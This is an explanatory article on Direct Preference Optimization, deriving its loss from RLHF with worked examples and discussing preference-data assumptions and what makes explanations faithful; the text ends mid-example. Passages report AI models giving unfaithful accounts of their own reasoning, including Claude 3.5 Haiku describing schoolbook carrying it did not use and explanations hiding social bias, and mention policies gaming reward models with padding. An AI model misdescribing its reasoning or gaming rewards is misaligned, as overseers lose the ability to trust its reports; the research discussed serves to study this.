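# Direct Preference Optimization and its use for improving generated explanations

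## Learning from human judgements when there is no answer key

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training language models, the programs that write the text in systems such as ChatGPT. It uses pairs of outputs in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first version of ChatGPT. Developers have since used DPO or variants of it on many openly released models, including Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. The method suits tasks whose results no program can grade, such as writing explanations.

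Suppose someone asks why ice floats on water, and a model produces two explanations. The first is "Ice floats because it is less dense than water." The second is "When water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice that takes up about nine per cent more room. The same weight now fills a larger volume, so ice is lighter than the water it pushes aside." Both are true, but most readers who wanted to understand why ice floats would probably pick the second. Their choice comes without a score, a corrected text or a written reason. How could a model learn from such a choice to write better explanations of other things, such as tides or a refused loan?

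The problem would be much easier with an answer key. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the right number, or run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes learning from such checks as the newest part of the training that follows a model's first long pass over web text, and the part where most innovation now happens. The ice question has no such check, so readers have to judge the answers.

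### Outputs and their probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the output so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the output and repeats the process. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make an output with probability 0.01. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

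For an explanation of a hundred tokens the product is vanishingly small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, *y*ₜ its token at position *t*, *T* the number of tokens and π the policy. In the example with three tokens, the natural logarithms are about −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3, and the log-probability of the output is their sum, −4.6. No term in the sum can be positive, so long outputs tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, however good they are. This makes the raw log-probability a poor measure of quality. DPO instead compares how far training has moved the log-probability of one output with how far it has moved that of another.

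The simplest way to change these numbers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or collect good outputs, and training raises the log-probability of each token in them. A model trained only on web text needs some training of this kind before it will answer questions at all. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without such training, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" by naming George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had SFT and then several other kinds of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

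For explanations, though, SFT requires people to write good examples, and many people who can tell a clear account of ice or tides from a muddled one could not write the clear one themselves. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also include the worse response. Training on the second ice explanation alone makes the model more likely to produce it but doesn't indicate that the first was worse, whereas a comparison, as Lambert points out, also gives the model a response to avoid.

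A preference pair records one such comparison as a prompt, the output the judge preferred (the chosen output) and the output the judge turned down (the rejected output). Pairs are easy to collect, but each contains very little information, because a judge who barely preferred the second ice explanation produces the same record as one who found the first useless.

### From comparisons to a trained model

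Before DPO, the standard way to train on preference pairs was RLHF. OpenAI established the usual three-stage process with InstructGPT in 2022, then carried its methods over to ChatGPT.

The first stage is SFT, on roughly 10,000 examples in Lambert's summary of the recipe. In the second, the developers sample two or more outputs from the fine-tuned model for each prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added final layer that produces a single number predicting how people would judge the output. Developers commonly relate choices to scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between the outputs' hidden quality scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and a lead of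 one point raises it to about 73 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible under this assumption. In the ice example, the person's choice would push the second explanation's score above the first's. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts at this stage, which was enough for the reward model to learn what preferred outputs have in common and to score new ones.

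The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy generates outputs for another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs with high scores. Because picking a token is a discrete step, the developers cannot use the ordinary training method of directly differentiating the score with respect to the policy's parameters. The algorithm they usually use instead is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

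Training the policy only to maximise its score would go wrong, because the reward model has learned only from outputs of the fine-tuned model, and its scores become less reliable as the text moves away from those outputs. If readers had tended to pick longer explanations, the reward model might give its highest scores to padding that no reader wants, and the policy would learn to produce it. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The developers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and measure the policy's distance from it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over outputs that the policy writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy becomes more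 likely to write outputs that the reference model would rarely have produced. For an output that training has made ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3.

A setting called beta multiplies the penalty. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the outputs varied, whereas training on reward alone can narrow them to a few high-scoring answers.

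This procedure takes a lot of computation because the developers have to train several large models and sample from the policy throughout the last stage. Rafailov and colleagues also call it complex and often unstable. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. Its loss function compares the policy's log-probabilities with those of the reference model. Lambert stresses in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the textbook's chapter on DPO and related methods, that DPO can use the same preference data as the earlier procedure.

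### Scoring against a reference text

Human judgements cost money, so researchers have long tried to do without them. Usually, someone writes one reference explanation for each question, and a program measures how closely an output resembles it. ROUGE, a family of scores used mostly for summaries, counts shared words. In its basic form, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's single words that also occur in the output. ROUGE-2 is the same measure for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

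If the reference is the short ice explanation, "Ice floats because it is less dense than water", the false output "Ice floats because it is more dense than water" shares eight of its nine words and scores 0.89. The true output "Frozen water takes up more room for the same weight" shares only one and scores 0.11. The effect is milder in real texts, which are longer, but it runs in the same direction. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) describes a system that paraphrases explanations of fact-checks to make them easier to read. The rewording keeps the meaning and necessarily lowers the ROUGE score, though many of the drops were not statistically significant.

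*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) tries to fix this by comparing meanings instead of spellings. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and two older word-matching scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a neural network to turn each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it, so "imported" and "foreign" can have similar embeddings. It finds the most similar output token for each reference token and averages these similarities. It then does the same in the other direction, from output to reference, and combines the two averages into one score. BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than earlier scores did on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems.

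A "why" question often has several good answers with different content, whereas the source sentence fixes the content of a translation and leaves only the wording free. In one item from *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark of explanations about images, the question is whether the people in a picture are flying kites at the beach. The correct answer is no, and the human reference explanation is that a construction site is different from a beach. One system explained that people cannot be flying kites while standing on a street. That explanation is clumsy, but the street is a relevant reason, and a score that matches synonyms would not match "street" with "construction site". Across the benchmark's 3,566 rated explanations, the best correlation between an automatic score and human ratings was only 0.293, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

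### What makes an explanation good

A judge working without a reference text still has to decide what makes an explanation good, and "good" can mean at least four things. A correct explanation makes true statements that support the right answer. A plausible explanation is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, as Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) define it in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, so in practice it convinces people. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer. A useful explanation helps its reader do something, such as solve a problem or decide whether to trust the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary, and warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may still misdescribe the model's decision process.

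An explanation can be correct, plausible and useful to some readers without describing how a model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports two paths working in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. That explanation is correct as arithmetic, plausible to anyone who went to school, and useful to a child learning to add. But it is unfaithful to the model's own computation, so it would not help an engineer predict which sums the model was likely to get wrong. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people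 had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the two paths may not be a complete account, but they are hard to reconcile with carrying the 1.

An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer a question, read a model's explanation and answer again. They counted the explanation as useful only if a wrong first answer became right. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's explanation got both of its dates wrong, placing the start of the movement in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but it still led readers to the right answer, yes. Another explanation described the musician Jeffrey Atkins as a good friend of 50 Cent who had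 recorded with him. It reads well enough, but it left people with the false belief that the two men get along.

Both cases come from a set of yes-or-no questions on which Joshi and colleagues found 18 per cent of explanations useful, while 35 per cent left readers with a wrong answer. In the remaining 47 per cent, readers were right both before and after, so the test could not detect whether the explanation helped. The 18 per cent therefore counts only explanations after which readers went from a wrong answer to a right one, and it describes models that are now several generations old.

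Unfaithful explanations do the most harm when nobody would accept the model's real reasons. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) changed one concept at a time in a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and compared the concepts that affected the answer with those the explanation implied had affected it. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence on the answer.

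This matters for preference training because a reader who picks one of two explanations is mainly reporting which is more plausible. A physicist would reject a false account of why ice floats, but a lay reader might not. Neither could tell by reading alone whether an explanation of a refused loan matches what the model computed. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the demand for friendly, convincing output may be reducing faithfulness, though they did not measure this. With DPO, developers can use judgements based on something other than readers' taste. They can mark as chosen whichever explanation helped people correct their answers, or whichever let an observer predict what the model would do on other inputs, and training will then favour explanations of that sort. For faithfulness, they have to rely on indirect tests because, as Sun points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process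 directly, and tests that rest on different assumptions can give different results for the same explanation.

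## How DPO turns pairwise judgements into a training loss

DPO receives the same kind of preference pair whether a lay reader, a physicist or a comprehension test picks the better explanation of floating ice. To train on these pairs, developers need a loss, a number computed from the model's probabilities that falls as the model fits the judgements better. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from reinforcement learning, the last stage of RLHF. Earlier researchers had already found an exact solution for that stage, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula so that it gives the reward for which a given policy would be best. This let them replace the reward model with the policy and fit the policy to the pairs directly.

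### The policy that solves the RLHF objective

For each prompt *x*, the last stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for output *y*, and 𝔼 is the average over the policy's outputs. The subscript "ref" marks the reference model, and the second term is beta times the KL divergence from it.

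The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's outputs, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by beta and reversing the sign turns the problem into finding the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

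The right-hand side has almost the form of another KL divergence, this time between the policy and the denominator, which is the reference probability of each output multiplied by *e* to the power of reward over beta. But these products don't add up to 1 across all outputs, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total fixes this:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

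The division changes the average only by log *Z*(*x*), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy, written π*, is therefore the normalised distribution itself:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model could give only three explanations of why ice floats. The table shows the formula's results for made-up rewards and two values of beta.

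| Explanation | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, beta 0.1 | Best policy, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice is light | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Ice is less dense than water | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Freezing water expands, so ice is less dense | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

With beta at 0.1, the rewards multiply the reference probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The products add up to 2.79, which is *Z*, and dividing each product by *Z* gives the fourth column. With beta at 1, the same rewards barely change the policy. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes that the best policy approaches the reference model as beta grows without limit, and that probability gathers on the outputs with the highest reward as beta shrinks towards zero. If the reference model gives an output zero probability, the best policy does too,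 whatever the reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but they give most texts a probability so small that it is effectively zero.

Nobody can use the formula this way with a real model, because *Z* is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of exactly 100 tokens. Even estimating *Z* takes a lot of computation, according to Rafailov and colleagues.

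### From the reward to the loss

Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the output to the reference model's. It is positive when the output is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative when it is less probable. In the example with beta at 0.1, the three explanations have implicit rewards of −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. Each is lower than the original reward by the same amount, 0.103 (beta times log *Z*), so the gaps between them are unchanged.

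The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing but these gaps. In symbols, the probability that a person prefers output *y*₁ to output *y*₂ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Now replace each reward by the expression above. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the term with *Z* appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the implicit rewards, written *r̂*, are left:

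$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sum that nobody could compute has gone. The implicit rewards still contain the best policy, which is unknown, and DPO puts the policy in training in its place. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, go by the symbol θ. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the right θ is the one that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Minimising the average negative logarithm of their probability achieves this, and that average is the DPO loss:

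$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y*⁺ is the chosen output, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and the average is over the preference pairs. Developers fit an ordinary reward model with the same loss, but with its scores in place of the two implicit rewards.

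The difference inside σ is the scaled margin. Zhao regroups its four log-probabilities to bring out what it measures:

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right]$$

The first logarithm is the log-odds of the chosen output against the rejected one under the policy, and the second is the same log-odds under the reference model. The margin is therefore beta times the change in log-odds since training began, so it starts at zero for every pair, including those the reference model already ranked correctly. Because the loss depends only on this change, it can fall even while the chosen output becomes less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor.

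### Why nothing is lost by writing the reward this way

A reward can be any function of prompt and output, whereas an implicit reward has to come from probabilities that add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constraint doesn't limit which pairwise judgements an implicit reward can represent.

Rafailov et al. call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *f*(*x*). For example, adding ten points to every explanation of ice, and none to any explanation of tides, produces an equivalent reward. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, since the ten points cancel when one ice explanation's reward is subtracted from another's. They also lead to the same best policy, because in the formula for π* the extra points multiply both *Z* and the reference probability of every ice explanation by the same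 factor, which cancels. So no set of comparisons could reveal which of two equivalent rewards people really had, but the difference doesn't matter for training the policy.

Every family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member that is an implicit reward. Subtracting beta times log *Z*(*x*), which depends only on the prompt, from any member of the family gives this reward. It is unique because two implicit rewards in the same family would correspond to policies whose probabilities for a given prompt differ by a constant factor, and that factor must be 1 because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The proof requires the reference model to give every output a nonzero probability.

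Implicit rewards can therefore be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, so an explanation of tides with a higher implicit reward than an explanation of ice isn't necessarily the better explanation.

The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, which a real network cannot do because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward models and policies available to them cover the same set of reward functions. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a small case where the true reward lies outside the set.

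In one example, a policy with a single parameter picks among three outputs with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Raising the parameter makes the first output more probable and the second less probable. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first output and the third. People mostly pick the first, so DPO raises the parameter to fit their choices, which also makes the second output, the best of the three, less likely. The policy's average reward falls, even though the data contain no mistakes beyond the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model allows for. RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids this outcome because it penalizes policies for moving away from the starting policy, so any policy with a lower average reward would score worse than the starting one. A large language model has billions of parameters rather than one, so the example proves that the problem can occur but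 doesn't show how often it does.

### Reading the gradient

To lower the loss, training software computes its gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small step the other way. For one pair the loss is −log σ(*m*), and its rate of change with respect to the margin is −σ(−*m*). The reference model's terms drop out of the margin's own gradient because that model is frozen. Together these give

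$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^{-}) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^{+})\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *r̂* is the implicit reward under the policy in training and ∇ stands for the gradient. A step against this gradient pushes up the log-probability of the chosen output, through the first ∇ term inside the brackets, and pushes down that of the rejected output, through the second. The factor σ(…) in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that fixes how hard the pair pushes. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, labels it "how wrong". If the rejected output's implicit reward is 4 points above the chosen output's, the weight is 0.98; if it is 4 points below, the weight is 0.02. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, as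 *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, and the weight falls steadily as the margin grows. Training therefore spends most of its effort on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly or barely ranks at all.

The weight also constrains how far the policy drifts from the reference model. The loss contains no separate penalty for drift, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. In the gradient, the reference model's probabilities appear only inside the weight. Without the weight, every pair would push equally hard throughout training, no matter how far the policy had already moved. Since a log-probability has no lower limit, such training could go on making rejected outputs less probable indefinitely.

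Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted version, which raises the log-probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones. They kept it as a baseline on a simple task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. On summaries of Reddit posts, its outputs were generally meaningless. Its summary of a post by a man whose date had not answered his messages consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when", over and over. The researchers therefore left the method out of their comparisons on summaries and dialogue.

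### One pair, worked through

This example uses a single preference pair and a beta of 0.1, the default in the original experiments. The reference model gives the chosen explanation a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected explanation starts out about 7.4 times as probable (*e*²). The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, and the pair's weight is 0.5. After some training, the numbers are as follows:

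| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −40 | −38 |
| Policy log-probability | −39 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (log-ratio × 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The scaled margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the loss has fallen to −log σ(0.4) ≈ 0.513, and the weight has fallen to σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. The chosen explanation is now 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one.

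The odds between the two explanations have shifted by a factor of about 55, but because beta is small, the predicted chance of a person preferring the chosen one has risen only from 50 to 60 per cent. With beta at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 2, a loss of 0.127 and a weight of 0.12. The pair would have lost three-quarters of its initial weight instead of a fifth. A larger beta thus keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because each pair's weight falls sooner.

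Suppose 100 people compare these two explanations, and 60 prefer the first while 40 prefer the second. At a margin of 0.4, each of the 60 judgements pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.40, and each of the 40 pushes it down with a weight of 0.60. Both sides total 24, so the policy stops changing. RLHF would lead to the same policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the formula for the best policy so that its log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by beta. Here that gives −2 + 0.4/0.1 = +2. With only one judgement, there is no opposing judgement to balance it, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

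Yang and colleagues use the same equation to criticise DPO. If the reward gap between the explanations were only 0.1, the best policy would have log-odds of −2 + 1 = −1, and the rejected explanation would still be 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. A policy with log-probabilities of −39.5 and −38.5 would have these log-odds, and its loss, 0.644, would be lower than at the start. They conclude from cases like this that DPO and RLHF have the same goal only when the best policy gives the chosen output the higher probability in every pair. This conclusion seems too strong, because the derivation never uses such a condition, and with enough judgements both methods would reach log-odds of −1 in this example.

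Their practical warning is sounder. A falling loss does not prove that the policy has become more likely to write the chosen output than the rejected one. The weight shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy doesn't yet give the chosen output the higher probability. Had the reference log-odds been −50 instead of −2, the margin would have reached 5 by the time the two explanations were equally probable, and the weight would have dropped to 0.007.

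### Rankings of more than two outputs

Judges sometimes put several outputs in order. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best output from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At every step the chance of picking an output is proportional to *e* to the power of its reward. For *K* outputs ranked from *y*₁ (best) to *y*ₖ (worst), the probability of the whole ranking is

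$$p(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\,\hat r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\,\hat r(x,y_j)}}$$

The implicit reward can replace the true reward here because *Z* cancels again. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which is the ordinary DPO loss when there are two outputs. With three outputs, each of the six possible rankings starts with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, because all implicit rewards are zero before training. If training changes the implicit rewards to 0.1, 0 and −0.3, the probability of ranking the outputs in that order rises to 0.22.

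Splitting a ranking of three outputs into three pairs and adding up their DPO losses gives a different result from the ranking version. At the start of training, the three pairs together would have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, because treating them as independent allows circular judgements, in which the first output beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Lambert reports that developers use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

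A ranking loss can also handle judgements that leave some outputs unordered. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) counts one program as better than another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. The loss uses the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with these comparisons. The method samples new programs throughout training, so it is closer to reinforcement learning than to DPO on a fixed set of pairs. On a small programming task, the policy reached a 90 per cent chance of writing a fully correct program after 96,000 to 100,000 samples on average, while training that rewarded only complete success had not reached that level after 512,000. The same rule could apply to explanations, although the paper tested only tasks that a program can check. One explanation would rank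 above another if it were both clearer and more accurate, and the two would be left unordered if one were clearer and the other more accurate.

### What one training step computes

For ordinary pairs, a training step starts from a batch of them (64 in most of the original experiments) and goes through these operations:

1. Run the policy over each prompt followed by its chosen output, and add up the log-probabilities of the output's tokens. Do the same for the rejected output.
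2. Obtain the same two sums from the reference model.
3. Subtract the reference model's sum from the policy's for each output, which gives the two log-ratios.
4. Subtract the rejected output's log-ratio from the chosen output's and multiply by beta, which gives the margin *m*.
5. Compute −log σ(*m*) for each pair and average over the batch.
6. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the policy's parameters, and adjust them by a small step.

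The third, fourth and fifth operations take about four lines of code. Developers usually also record the two implicit rewards, each log-ratio multiplied by beta, to monitor training. The policy generates no text during training because both outputs are already in the data. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its sums for the whole dataset before training and then remove the model from memory. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory use by about half.

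## What DPO assumes about the preference data

DPO will train on any set of preference pairs, even if the labels are random, but the derivation of its loss guarantees a good policy only under certain conditions. A single hidden score per output must explain the judges' choices, and the judges must be similar enough that their choices can be pooled. The data must show how often each output wins, not only which one won. The pairs must also cover the kinds of text the policy might write, and the policy must be flexible enough to represent the reward behind the choices.

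RLHF shares most of these conditions because developers usually fit its reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fully flexible policy has the same optimum under both methods whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Switching from DPO to RLHF therefore doesn't solve the problem of contradictory comparisons.

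### One hidden score per output

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the gap between their scores, so the comparisons constrain one another. If 60 per cent of readers prefer explanation A to B, and 60 per cent prefer B to C, each gap is 0.405. The gap between A and C must then be 0.811, so 69 per cent of readers should prefer A to C. If the true figure is 95 per cent, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the readers' preferences put the explanations in a consistent order.

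Preferences can also be circular. Readers might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is shorter. Suppose 100 readers judge each pair and split 60 to 40 in these directions. A wins 60 comparisons against B and 40 against C, for a total of 100 out of 200, and B and C also win 100 each. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict the correct total number of wins for every output, and equal scores do this. All three implicit rewards therefore stay at zero, and DPO leaves the policy unchanged, even though most readers prefer one output in every pair.

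Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such violations with triangle-curl. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of outputs (A over B, B over C, C over A), square the sum, and average over random triples. Score gaps cancel around a triangle, so the Bradley-Terry model requires the sum to be zero, but the circle above gives 3 × 0.405 = 1.22. They prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when some set of scores fits, and that it limits how low the DPO loss can go. A bigger network can't remove this limit, though it can remove error from limited capacity.

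In the circular example, equal scores give a loss of 0.693 per comparison, while a model free to assign each pair its own probability could reach 0.673, so the excess loss is 0.02. Wills and colleagues define accuracy as how often training shifts the odds towards the output people prefer. They also prove that it falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, which is 0.20 here. The actual shortfall is 0.10, because equal scores get half the comparisons right and the best possible predictor gets 60 per cent. A developer watching only the loss could easily miss the problem because the excess is so small.

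One response is to stop giving each output a fixed score. Rafailov and colleagues mention the von Neumann winner, an idea from earlier research on learning from comparisons. It is a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. In the circular example, a policy that writes A, B and C equally often is a von Neumann winner. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point to a method by Munos and colleagues that looks for a similar equilibrium in language models, though it loses the simplicity of fixed scores.

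### Readers who disagree

Suppose that 60 per cent of readers prefer explanation A, 40 per cent prefer B, and there is no third explanation. The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of that split, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by *e* to the power of the gap divided by beta, which is 1.5 at a beta of 1 and about 58 at a beta of 0.1. If the reference model wrote the two explanations equally often, the trained policy would write A 60 per cent of the time at a beta of 1 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.1. Beta therefore limits drift from the reference model and also determines how often the policy writes the explanation that a modest majority prefers.

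A 60:40 split between two explanations, A and B, could come from readers who are each unsure, or from two groups that each always choose the same explanation. The split also doesn't show how strongly each group prefers its choice. Suppose 60 per cent of readers have a reward gap of 2 in favour of A, and the other 40 per cent have a gap of 5 in favour of B. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A wins 53 per cent of comparisons, and DPO fits a gap of 0.12 in A's favour, even though the average reward favours B by 0.8 (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2).

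According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), developers need some information about who gave which label to train one policy for the highest average reward. Knowing which two judgements came from the same person already helps, and a questionnaire can provide more information. The paper offers an improved version of DPO that uses these linked judgements, and a loss that does converge on the average reward but requires people of every type to label every pair. It finds a tension between reaching the right answer with unlimited data and making good use of limited data. Averaging rewards also assumes that the strength of preferences can be compared across people, and the paper adopts average reward as a natural choice rather than deriving it from the labels.

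Linking judgements from the same reader can reveal disagreement that separate pairwise labels hide. If half the readers always rank three explanations A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50:50, as if everyone were guessing. Two answers from one person would help distinguish this division from guessing, because a reader who picks A over B would always pick B over C. Full rankings would also distinguish them, since only two of the six possible orders would ever appear. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning applied to collective decisions, describes a proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels alone can be insufficient, which they use to argue for three-way judgements or other richer feedback.

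Chidambaram and colleagues also train a separate policy for each type of reader. Their method guesses each person's type, fits a policy to each type, uses the policies to revise the guesses, and repeats. This seems more natural for explanations than averaging, because a novice and a physicist need different explanations of why ice floats. Developers would still have to choose a policy for each new user. If they know the reader's level, they can put it in the prompt, and much of the disagreement in the preference data then becomes a difference between prompts.

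Pooling has stranger effects when the data contain more than two outputs. If developers compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their total share of wins. This is the Borda count of voting theory, a parallel that Mohri and Zhong credit to Gölz and colleagues. Suppose 60 per cent of readers are novices who rank the explanations A, B, C, and 40 per cent are experts who rank them B, C, A:

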